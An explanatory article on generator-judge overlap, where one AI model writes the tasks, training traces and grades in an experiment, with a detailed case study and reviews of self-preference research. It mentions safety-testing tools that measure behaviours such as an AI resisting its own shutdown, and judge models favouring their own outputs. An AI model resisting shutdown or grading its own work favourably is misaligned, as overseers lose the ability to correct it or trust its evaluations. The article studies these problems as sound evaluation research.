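# Generator-judge overlap: bias when one AI model writes the training data, the tests and the verdicts

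## Background: how one model comes to write the data, the tests and the verdicts

Generator-judge overlap occurs in artificial intelligence research when one language model, or a closely related pair, writes the material for an experiment and grades the results. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Current models follow written instructions well enough to do work that researchers used to do by hand, such as writing test questions, working out the answers and marking other models' attempts. The overlap is a problem for measurement because the model's habit or mistake can enter the experiment in several places and push the result in the same direction each time.

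### The pipeline, step by step

Suppose researchers want to make a small model better at spotting logical fallacies. They first ask a strong model to write a few hundred tasks, each a short passage with a question, and store the strong model's answer with each task. They set some of the tasks aside for the final test and use the rest for training.

The strong model next writes the procedures, which are step-by-step instructions for each skill. These go into the model's prompt (the text a model receives before it answers). The strong model may start from a person's one-line description of each fallacy and rewrite it as numbered steps with a worked example.

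The strong model now solves the training tasks itself, with the procedure in view, and writes out its reasoning. Each worked answer is called a trace. If the model is an agent that searches the web, runs programs or uses other tools over many steps, researchers usually call the whole recorded run a trajectory. Some traces are bad, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers check them and keep only the ones that pass. The checker may be an ordinary program, but it is often a language model.

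The corpus is everything written before anyone grades the small model's answers: the tasks with their stored answers, the procedures and the traces. The generator is the model that wrote the corpus.

The small model is the student, and it learns from the traces by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training of a model to imitate example answers. The training program goes through each trace one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the student so that the next token becomes more probable. For a task *x* and a trace made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it makes this quantity as small as possible:

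loss = − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

No term in that sum depends on whether the trace is correct or on which parts of it demonstrate the skill, so the generator's phrasing, layout and mistakes count as much as its reasoning.

Finally, the student answers the test tasks, and a judge, either a model or a person, grades each answer. A simple program can check a yes-or-no answer against the stored one, but longer answers need a judge that can read them, which in most current work is a strong model. The researchers then compare pass rates, for example before and after fine-tuning, and report the difference as the effect of the training.

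Nothing in this sequence requires the generator and the judge to be the same model. When they are, the experiment resembles a school where one geography teacher writes the textbook, sets the exam and marks the papers. If the teacher is fond of rivers and both the book and the exam are mostly about them, pupils who used the book can outscore pupils who didn't. A colleague from another school could re-mark the papers and confirm that every mark is right, but that wouldn't show whether the book teaches geography, because the teacher who wrote it also chose all the questions.

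### Why one model gets all the jobs

Until recently, people did most of this work. Mind2Web 2, a test for agents that do research on the web, used tasks written by people and scoring scripts that people had refined. AI safety tests took even more manual work. According to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, testing a model's conduct by hand meant building an artificial environment with its tools and documents, running the model in it, reading the transcripts and adding up the results.

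Cost is the most obvious reason for the change. *Let It Flow* (2025), which covers the training of a programming agent, calls building and validating such data by hand "prohibitively expensive", because every task needs a working software environment and a way to tell success from failure. Speed is another reason. According to *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), new models reach the top of a benchmark (a standard test) within months of its release, while a new test set curated by people is slow to build and, for some languages, may not be feasible at all. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where no labelled test is available, as may happen when a public agency in Norway wants to know which of two models is safer in Norwegian.

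Researchers also want the best available model to write their examples, since the student will copy them. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write both the tasks and the trajectories because that model had done well on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The founding result for grading by models is a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) credits that study with making model judges an accepted substitute for human annotators.

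These arguments support using a strong model at a particular step, but none supports using the same model at every step. That happens mostly because a team that trusts a model, has paid for access and has tuned its prompts has little reason to look for another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that combining data generation and judging makes training and evaluation more efficient, but they also show that judges favour students trained on text from a related model. Awareness of the risk doesn't reliably change the practice. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) notes the concern that generated data may pass on the biases of the model behind it, yet uses language models both to generate data and to judge. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (January 2026) found that research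 had concentrated on how to generate data and paid limited attention to their quality.

### The practice in training

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the QUEST family of open models for web research on about 8,000 synthetic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 browsed the web starting from trending search terms and wrote the tasks and a rubric for each. Each rubric was a tree of conditions that a good answer must meet. The same model then screened the rubrics, and the team discarded tasks whose rubrics could not be made consistent. For open-ended tasks, the model also wrote the reference report that a judge compared with later answers.

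The overlap in QUEST is only partial. A different model, Tongyi DeepResearch, produced the trajectories, and GPT-5 wrote the scoring scripts for tasks with checkable answers. Xie and colleagues also tested the finished models on eight existing benchmarks, so the main results do not depend on tasks that Claude wrote. The results do depend on the generator's tasks when an experiment uses the same model to generate its training data and its final test.

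In the tool-use training data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), language models played every role in the conversation: the customer, the assistant and the software tools that the assistant called. A model judge filtered the data. The developers also dropped scenarios in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. This is sensible if the aim is useful training examples, but it means that the models' own abilities helped determine which scenarios stayed in the data.

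### The practice in safety testing

AI safety researchers use the same arrangement to study how models behave, usually without training a student. They call the model being tested the target, and the corpus is the set of scenarios they give it.

Anthropic's tool Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a target model shows one chosen behaviour, such as resisting its own shutdown. It works in four stages. First, a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and writes out what to measure. It then invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out. Next, it acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and making up the output of any tools. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 did all four stages for the published benchmarks, which covered four behaviours and 16 targets and took a few days to devise and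 produce. Opus 4.1 was also among the targets in a closer study of one behaviour, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should be neutral.

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of several judge models. Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same ordering throughout). They say it probably did well partly because they had refined the judging prompts on the failures of Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agreement is still respectable, and many studies do less checking.

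It is a check on only the fourth stage, though, and other results in the same work show how much depends on the earlier ones. When the team asked different models to invent politically loaded questions, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democratic side more than any other model's. In another trial, the team kept the scenarios and the judge, Opus 4.1, fixed and changed only the model that acted the scenarios out. One target had instructions to grow more peppy as a conversation went on. It scored about one point higher than an ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and about six points higher when the other models did. Because the judge was the same, the difference came entirely from the conversations it was given.

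Petri, Anthropic's companion tool, tests a wider range of behavior. A researcher supplies a paragraph of instructions, called a seed. An auditor model uses the seed to invent a user, write the target model's instructions and hold a long conversation with the target, going back to try another approach when the target resists. A judge model then scores the transcript on up to 38 dimensions. When Anthropic handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in 2026, it reported that the tool had been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and that the UK's AI Security Institute also used it. The sample command in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation tests an OpenAI model with one Claude model as auditor and another as judge.

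Users can choose different models as auditor and judge. For the results in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors from different companies each ran all 181 seeds on every target, and three judges from three companies scored each of the 362 transcripts. People had also reviewed and revised the existing seeds. Using several models costs more, so Gautam and colleagues recommend using the same model for both roles by default. They varied the target, auditor and judge separately in their auditing tool, SimpleAudit. Judges disagreed about absolute scores, but much of that disagreement disappeared when the researchers compared one target with another, because a harsh judge gives both targets lower scores. Changing the auditor did alter the comparison. They concluded that the auditor is the crucial design choice and that users may as well save money by using the same model as the judge.

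That is a reasonable tradeoff if the judge is the smaller concern. It also suggests that the routine check, changing the judge, tests the less important part of the setup.

### Kinds of error, and kinds of relation between models

A judge's errors can be random or correlated. Random errors add noise to a comparison and can make a real difference look smaller, but they do not favour either side, and their effect on an average over *n* answers shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. Correlated errors have a common cause that pushes many verdicts the same way, so grading more answers does not remove them. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to grade its own outputs higher than they deserve, is a correlated error. When Petri was released, SiliconANGLE (2025) raised the related concern that Petri's judges often rely on the same underlying models it tests and may inherit their biases.

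Two judges' errors can also be correlated, so higher agreement can mean that the judges are more accurate or only that their errors are more alike. Suppose two judges each get 10% of their pass-or-fail verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the answers, including 1% where both are wrong. If their errors are identical, they agree on every answer, but each is still wrong on 10%.

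This is why researchers look for a second judge in another model family. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a generator and a judge can be related: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. Judges from different families are still not fully independent. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that they share much of the text they were first trained on.

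### What a second judge looks at

Cross-family re-judging, in which a judge from another model family grades the same answers again, has become the standard reply to worries about overlap. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a paper on training agents to respect limits on what they may access, is a recent example. GLM-5.2 judged 4,413 generated trajectories and passed 2,871 for training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then judged a random sample of 100 and agreed on 91. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%, but even 84% suggests that the filter doesn't depend heavily on which of the two models runs it.

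However, both judges read the same trajectories and applied the same criteria, so they could have agreed just as often if the tasks had been lopsided or the criteria badly chosen. Judging-stage bias is error in a study's conclusion that comes from who grades the answers, while corpus-stage bias is error that comes from who wrote the corpus, regardless of who does the grading.

In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the procedures, tasks and traces, and then to grade the students. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the answers again, every finding kept its direction. This second grading checked only the verdicts. Strozzi described the overlap in the corpus as "structurally unbounded" by that check, and thought any remaining bias was more likely to come from there.

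## An experiment in which one model did four jobs

Strozzi, an applied mathematician at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, wanted to know what a small model learns from worked answers that follow a procedure. It might get better at using whatever procedure is in its prompt, or it might only copy the format of a good answer, with numbered steps and a conclusion on the last line. He worked alone on a small budget (an early series of five training runs cost about $15), and he gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the writing and nearly all of the grading.

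Opus 4.7 was an obvious choice at the time. Anthropic had released it in April 2026 as its flagship public model, and the company's own chart showed it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on several benchmarks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

### The four jobs

Strozzi began by picking 40 skills by hand. The first ones came from *Skill-Mix* (2023), a test in which a model writes a few sentences on a random topic while illustrating several skills at once, and he then added more. The list covers logical fallacies, forms of deduction, cognitive biases, ways of interpreting a text and spatial reasoning. At this stage each entry only described the skill.

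Opus's first job was to turn each description into a procedure. It used the format from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for packages of instructions that help a model with a particular kind of work. Each procedure had ordered steps, a note on when to use them, constraints, and worked examples of right and wrong use.

Next, Opus wrote 15 tasks for each skill, 600 in all, knowing which skill each task was meant to exercise. Strozzi set aside 400 for training and 200 for testing, with five test tasks per skill. Of the test tasks, 122 were yes-or-no questions, 23 required a single word, 22 required a ranking and 33 were open-ended.

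Opus then solved the training tasks with the matching procedure in its prompt and graded its own solutions. The 353 traces that passed became the training set. This filter can remove mistakes that Opus recognises when grading, but any mistake it accepts stays in the training set.

The students were the 0.8B, 2B and 4B models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, where "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), rated the 4B version the most intelligent model under 5 billion parameters. Strozzi trained the students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set, called an adapter.

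Each student answered every test task twice, once with the matching procedure in its prompt and once without. Opus's last job was to judge the answers. Strozzi tested each student before and after training. For comparison, he also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, without training it.

### From pass rates to a Δ-lift

The procedure effect, written Δ, measures how much a model gains from having the procedure in its prompt:

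Δ = pass rate with the procedure − pass rate without it

A negative Δ means that the model did worse with the instructions than without them. The Δ-lift is the change in that effect after fine-tuning:

Δ-lift = Δ after fine-tuning − Δ before fine-tuning

Before training, for example, the 4B student passed 170 of the 200 tasks without the procedure and 168 with it, so Δ was 0.840 − 0.850 = −0.010. After training, it passed 184 without and 197 with, so Δ was 0.985 − 0.920 = +0.065. The Δ-lift is 0.065 − (−0.010) = +0.075, or 15 tasks out of 200.

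| Model | Before training: without / with procedure | Δ before | After training: without / with procedure | Δ after | Δ-lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.665 / 0.590 | −0.075 | 0.710 / 0.705 | −0.005 | +0.070 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.755 / 0.815 | +0.060 | 0.815 / 0.915 | +0.100 | +0.040 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.850 / 0.840 | −0.010 | 0.920 / 0.985 | +0.065 | +0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.955 / 0.985 | +0.030 | – | – | – |

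Strozzi subtracts twice because training can raise scores without teaching the model to use procedures. The 4B student improved by 14 tasks without the procedure and by 29 with it. He argues that if it had learned only to format its answers properly, it would have gained equally in both conditions and the Δ-lift would be zero. He takes the 15 extra tasks as evidence that it learned something about using procedures.

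I'd be wrong to call that argument airtight, and Strozzi doesn't.

Every training example had a procedure in the prompt, so the student learned all its new habits, including layout, in that setting. Those habits may be stronger when the prompt contains a procedure than when it doesn't. Some of the training also carried over to prompts without a procedure, where 35 of the trained 4B student's 200 answers referred to a "skill block" that wasn't in the prompt. Nearly all of those 35 answers still passed.

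One of the five early runs shows how badly a Δ-lift can mislead. Strozzi retrained the top six layers of the 0.8B student directly instead of adding an adapter. Under the grading method he was using then, Δ rose from −0.115 to +0.150, a lift of 0.265, more than three times any of the main results. But the pass rate without the procedure had dropped from 0.625 to 0.465. Strozzi read the failed answers and found that the student had come to depend on a procedure and made one up when none was given, so he rejected the result. The main results don't have this problem, since all three students improved both with and without the procedure.

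### Procedures helped some untrained models and hurt others

Before any training, the 0.8B student solved 15 fewer tasks with the procedures than without them, the 2B student solved 12 more, the 4B student two fewer and Haiku six more. Strozzi describes the pattern as a W and offers a reason for each point on it. The smallest student makes errors at every step and can't recover from them. The 2B student benefits from checks it would otherwise skip. The 4B student can already solve most of the tasks directly, and the steps sometimes lead it to a worse conclusion. Haiku is strong enough to use the steps without getting stuck in them.

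These explanations are plausible, but the second dip in the W is a difference of two tasks, and Strozzi reports no significance test for any of the untrained models.

He also concludes that training adds most where the procedure did harm at first, and he predicts smaller lifts for 8B and 14B students. Some of that pattern is arithmetic. The Δ-lift subtracts the starting Δ, so a student whose starting Δ is low by chance will tend to show a large lift whatever the training did. The larger students also had larger adapters, so differences between students are harder to attribute to size alone.

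The outcome depends on a small number of tasks. Strozzi's significance tests imply that the trained 4B student passed 14 tasks only with the procedure and one only without it, while the other 185 had the same result either way. For the trained 2B student, the counts were 30 and 10. He gives 95% intervals for Δ after training, from +0.040 to +0.160 at 2B and from +0.030 to +0.105 at 4B, but none for the Δ-lift. If the untrained 2B student's Δ is about as uncertain as the trained student's, and the two errors are independent, the interval for the 2B lift is roughly −0.045 to +0.125.

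Strozzi argues that comparisons of the lifts are robust to this noise because each lift has its own starting measurement. That seems backwards, because subtracting a second noisy measurement adds noise. Three positive lifts are still better evidence than one, though all three come from the same 200 tasks.

### A fault in the answer format led to more grading by Opus

At first, Opus graded only the 33 open-ended tasks. For the other 167, a short program searched for a line beginning "ANSWER:" and checked what followed. Under this grading, the untrained 4B student scored zero out of 200, both with and without the procedure. Strozzi read a sample of its answers and found sound reasoning that didn't end with the required line. The missing line can't fully explain the score, because the student also scored zero on the open-ended tasks, which Opus was already grading. Strozzi doesn't explain this.

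The trained students had 353 examples of the required line to copy. Under the old method, the 4B student's pass rate with the procedure would have risen from zero to 0.880, but most of that apparent gain would have come from matching the layout.

The problem is common. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared this kind of pattern matching with a model's judgments of correctness across 36 models and 15 tasks. For a 4B model from the earlier Qwen3 generation, pattern matching understated accuracy by about 3 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 12 on mathematics and 20 on questions about a passage. They also had people label a sample of the answers, and these labels matched the judging model's 97.5% of the time.

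Strozzi considered a stricter prompt, a more tolerant grader, and a test made only of open-ended tasks. He chose the tolerant grader and had Opus judge everything. All the scores rose, and Haiku's rose most, by 0.170 without the procedure and 0.185 with it, because Haiku had never been trained on the required format. The trained 2B student had narrowly outscored Haiku with the procedure under the old method, 0.825 to 0.800, but scored lower under the new one, 0.915 to 0.985.

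The old method was also biased against the procedures, because a student following one would sometimes state its conclusion in the middle of a step, where the program missed it. Switching to Opus raised the trained students' Δ by 0.020 to 0.045.

This was a sensible repair, but it increased the number of tasks Opus graded from 33 to all 200. The best reassurance is that the lifts hardly changed where the two methods can be compared fairly. At 0.8B the lift was 0.065 with the program and 0.070 with Opus; at 2B it was 0.050 with the program and 0.040 with Opus. The program only matches text, so its grades don't depend on reasoning style, and Opus's leniency towards its own style is unlikely to have produced the lifts. However, the program still relied on the answers that came with Opus's tasks.

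### The check with GPT-5.4

To test Opus as a judge, Strozzi had GPT-5.4 grade the same answers. There were seven sets, one from each of the three students before training, one from each after training, and one from Haiku. Each set had 400 episodes (an episode is one answer to one task in one condition), for a total of 2,800. The two judges agreed on at least 93.25% of the episodes in every set, and Cohen's kappa was at least 0.754.

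Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects agreement for chance. If two judges both pass nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. The formula is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

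Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example with two obstetricians who classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. They agree that six are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they disagree on the other three, so the observed agreement pₒ is 17/20 = 0.85. One obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. By chance they would both say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, so the chance agreement pₑ is 0.52. This gives κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69.

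The same calculation gives Strozzi's lowest κ, for the untrained 4B student. Opus passed 338 of the student's 400 answers, GPT-5.4 passed 331, and the two judges gave the same verdict on 373. Judges with those pass rates would agree on 72.6% of answers by chance, so κ = (0.9325 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726) ≈ 0.754.

Strozzi did well to report both figures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers. Raw agreement was at least 33.8 percentage points higher than κ for every judge. GPT-5.4 matched the human verdicts 83.6% of the time, but its κ was only 0.457.

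However, kappa doesn't measure whether the disagreements favour one side of a comparison, which would affect Δ. The judges disagreed on 27 of the untrained 4B student's answers. Each passed 170 answers without the procedure, but with it GPT-5.4 passed seven fewer than the other judge. Δ was therefore −0.045 with GPT-5.4 as judge, compared with −0.010 with the other judge.

That shift of 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, is the largest in the study. Strozzi gives it as "0.035 pp" (percentage points), but the unit is a misprint. One changed verdict among 200 moves a pass rate by half a percentage point, so a shift of 0.035 points isn't possible.

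### What the second judge did to the lifts

A shift of 3.5 points is small next to a pass rate of 85%, but it is large next to lifts of 4 to 7.5 points. Recomputing each lift from GPT-5.4's verdicts gives a less tidy result:

| Student | Δ before: Opus / GPT-5.4 | Δ after: Opus / GPT-5.4 | Δ-lift: Opus | Δ-lift: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | −0.075 / −0.085 | −0.005 / 0.000 | +0.070 | +0.085 |
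| 2B | +0.060 / +0.085 | +0.100 / +0.100 | +0.040 | +0.015 |
| 4B | −0.010 / −0.045 | +0.065 / +0.060 | +0.075 | +0.105 |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of Opus, the lift at 2B falls from 0.040 to 0.100 − 0.085 = 0.015, or from eight tasks to three. At 4B, it rises from 0.075 to 0.060 − (−0.045) = 0.105, or from 15 tasks to 21. Strozzi reports both sets of numbers and correctly says that every lift stays positive. But his main finding, that the lift is "roughly uniform" across the three sizes, depends on the judge. The largest lift is less than twice the smallest by Opus's verdicts, but seven times the smallest by GPT-5.4's.

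Nearly all of this movement comes from the untrained students. For the trained ones, Δ shifted by at most 0.005 between judges. On the trained 2B student, the two judges gave identical verdicts on all 400 answers, even though 66 of those were to open-ended tasks. The judges probably had less to disagree about because trained students copied Opus's orderly layout and stated their conclusions plainly. Untrained students' answers were messier, and every lift depends on an untrained score.

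It isn't clear that GPT-5.4's numbers are more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose correctly 81.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, the version before the one Strozzi used, 95.6%. The choice of judge probably adds several points of uncertainty to each lift, on top of the sampling noise.

### The limits Strozzi stated

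Strozzi lists several weaknesses in his study. He trained each student once, with one seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), so he couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. He suggests three to five runs. The test had only 200 tasks. All the students belonged to the Qwen3.5 family, so the W may be specific to those models.

His earlier drafts show how sensitive the numbers are to details of the setup. He first ran the untrained 0.8B student in Ollama, a program for running open models, and the trained one in a different program. Under the original grading, the untrained student's Δ was +0.055 in Ollama and −0.115 in the other program, a gap more than twice the largest lift in the main results. The gap led him to conclude that the smallest student had learned only the answer format, but he withdrew this after running both versions in the same program.

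Strozzi left a more serious gap by not training a control student on 353 ordinary Opus answers unrelated to procedures. If that student showed the same Δ-lift, the benefit would come from practice in careful step-by-step reasoning and not from demonstrations of procedures. He estimates that running this control for all three sizes would take about one day on one graphics processor.

In one early run, he removed the procedures from the prompts in a 0.8B student's training examples but kept Opus's worked answers. That student passed 57% of the tasks when it had a procedure at test time, against 58.5% for the student that had seen procedures throughout training. Seeing the procedure in the prompt during training may therefore matter little. The comparison is rough, because the two runs also used different training methods and Opus had the procedures when it wrote the answers.

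Strozzi's last major concession is that GPT-5.4's check puts no limit on bias from the corpus. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) supports him with a formal argument that the outputs of models reading company filings can't, on their own, reveal an error the models share. As a next step, Strozzi proposes using a third model family or human raters, which would cost no more than about $100. He also acknowledges that Opus wrote each test task for a known skill and that the student then received the procedure for that same skill, which can by itself favour the procedures.

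For the same reason, he is cautious about his most striking result, in which the trained 4B student tied with Haiku at 197 tasks out of 200. The student had trained on Opus's tasks and traces, and Haiku had not.

The only test in the study that Opus didn't write was a set of 52 prompts Strozzi put together by hand to look for side effects. The 4B student answered all 34 scored factual questions correctly both before and after training. The trained 2B student made up answers to six of eight questions with false premises, where Strozzi says the untrained version would have refused. None of these prompts came with a procedure, so they can't show whether the Δ-lift would hold on tasks written by another author.

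## What changing the judge can show, and what it cannot

A second judge can expose errors specific to the first. If Opus had passed weak answers because they followed its own layout, nothing obvious would have led GPT-5.4 to pass them too, and the two sets of pass rates would have differed. They did differ to some extent, since two of Strozzi's three lifts moved by at least 0.025 when he changed the judge.

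The effect can be much larger. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models each answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then grade all the answers from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B finished last on the panel's average but tied for first by its own grades. The researchers then simulated thousands of smaller evaluations, each with one randomly chosen judge, and the winner differed from the panel's winner in 51% of them.

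Their average scores for two of the models show what a second judge adds:

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash's answers | GPT-5.2's answers | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |

Three outside judges put Gemini slightly ahead, and Gemini's own grades gave it about the same margin. GPT-5.2 came first only in its own grades. Most of these averages are uncertain by 0.1 or 0.2 points, so the small leads may be noise, but the swing of about 0.6 points under GPT-5.2's grading probably isn't. Someone with only GPT-5.2's grades couldn't notice that swing, though grades from any one of the other judges would have been enough to suggest it.

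### How much judges favour their own work

Researchers have argued since 2024 about how common this kind of self-preference is. Panickssery and colleagues found that year that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offered a simpler explanation, which doesn't require any recognition. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

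perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) )

A text has low perplexity for a model if the model assigns high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Judges tended to prefer whichever answer had the lower perplexity for them, whether or not either answer was their own. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for low-perplexity text would look like self-preference. The same preference would also favor answers from a student that had learned to write like the judge.

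The early measurements did not account for the fact that a judge that scores its own answers above everyone else's may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with gold judgments, which stand in for the real quality of the answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8.5 on average and its rivals' answers 7.5. The raw gap is one point, but if the gold score for the judge's own answers is 8.3, the bias is only 0.2.

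*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, does without gold judgments. It compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 3 − 1 = 2. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

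A judge that prefers its own wrong answers may not be biased toward itself. A model that got a hard question wrong will have trouble spotting the mistake, and it might miss another model's mistake just as easily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures only how much more often a judge prefers its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from a model of about the same ability. By this measure, almost 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had found came from the judges' uncertainty.

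Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, went further and removed the prose. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, and did this 30 times. A simple classifier still identified which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The ten models then rated all 300 sets on a seven-point scale without being told which model had chosen them.

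Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge. With all ten judges, the estimated average self-preference was 0.18 points. Two judges used little of the scale, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

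The judges gave a set an average score of about 4.9 when the prompt described it as the judge's "own selection" and about 4.5 when it credited another language model. The real source of the set made no difference. All ten judges showed this pattern, so a grading prompt that mentions who wrote an answer can create a bias that blind grading would avoid.

This is good evidence that judges don't automatically favour their own choices. It can't rule out a preference for familiar wording, because the models wrote none of the text in the sets. Some judges may also be biased even though the average effect is near zero. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, it varied with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points.

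*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. In tests of up to 21 models, a model's success at recognising its own text depended heavily on the kind of text and how the question was asked. Models often identified whichever text they judged better as their own. When the other text came from a much stronger model, they did worse than chance because they chose that text.

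The same researchers then fine-tuned three models to recognise their own writing. Although the training covered only authorship, the rate at which the models preferred their own text in comparisons of two texts rose by a median of 25 percentage points. A finding that one version of a judge doesn't favour its own writing may therefore not hold for the next version.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even in judges that graded against detailed criteria. The bias grew with answer length on HealthBench (medicine) and LiveCodeBench (programming), and it was much stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines whether judges favour models from their own family. No judge in its panels grades its own output, so any bias that remains after adjusting for quality favours a related model.

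Self-preference in current judges is probably smaller than the first studies suggested, and it depends on the judge and the task. This makes it less of a concern when comparing systems that are 20 points apart, but a study that reports a lift of four to eight points still needs to check its own judge.

### Rankings that survived a second judge

Several recent papers have made that check. *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSE, a benchmark of 1,573 questions about the histories of 30 company projects. A typical question asks which promises were still open on a certain date. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the answers and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged them where needed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then regraded five systems' answers to 58 of the questions.

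On project summaries, Claude's scores were 9.2 to 15.3 points lower out of 100 than the GPT judge's, but the five systems stayed in the same order. Ding and colleagues point out that their best system led a basic search agent by 48.0 points with one judge and 48.1 with the other. That comparison is a favorable one, because some gaps changed more with the judge. A system that read the whole project history led the search agent by 10.6 points with the GPT judge but only 5.8 with Claude.

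A test for self-preference showed, if anything, the reverse. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, beat the GPT-based search agent by 18.2 points when GPT was the judge and by 12.2 when Claude was.

These results show that the rankings don't depend on GPT-5.6 Luna, at least on the five projects Ding and colleagues checked. Most of PULSE never depended on it, because a program grades 16 of the 18 question types against stored answers. Those stored answers matter more, and changing the judge doesn't test them. Fixed rules produced nearly all of them, and 19 automated checks guard against known faults. At one step, however, GPT-4o decided whether a later version of a document contained a change that an employee had promised. Its decisions settled 382 of the 2,017 promises in the data, and in 370 of those it decided that the employee had kept the promise. If GPT-4o counted too many promises as kept,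 the answer key contains those errors, and they affect every system's score.

*User as Code* (Li, 2026) reports a much larger re-grading. Li's system stores information about an AI assistant's user as program code, and the paper compares it with six alternatives on LOCOMO and LongMemEval, two public tests of memory for long conversations. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and graded the answers for all seven systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 then re-graded all 7,700 answers. The two judges' rankings of the systems were identical on each test, and κ was at least 0.74 for every system.

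Claude gave scores on LOCOMO that were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower than the original judge's, and the weaker systems generally lost more. The lead of Li's system over its nearest specialised rival therefore grew from 6.1 points to 7.5. Li concludes that the original judge didn't materially distort the comparison. He has good grounds for this, because other researchers wrote both tests and Gemini wrote the answers for every system, so any bias towards Gemini's prose would have helped them all.

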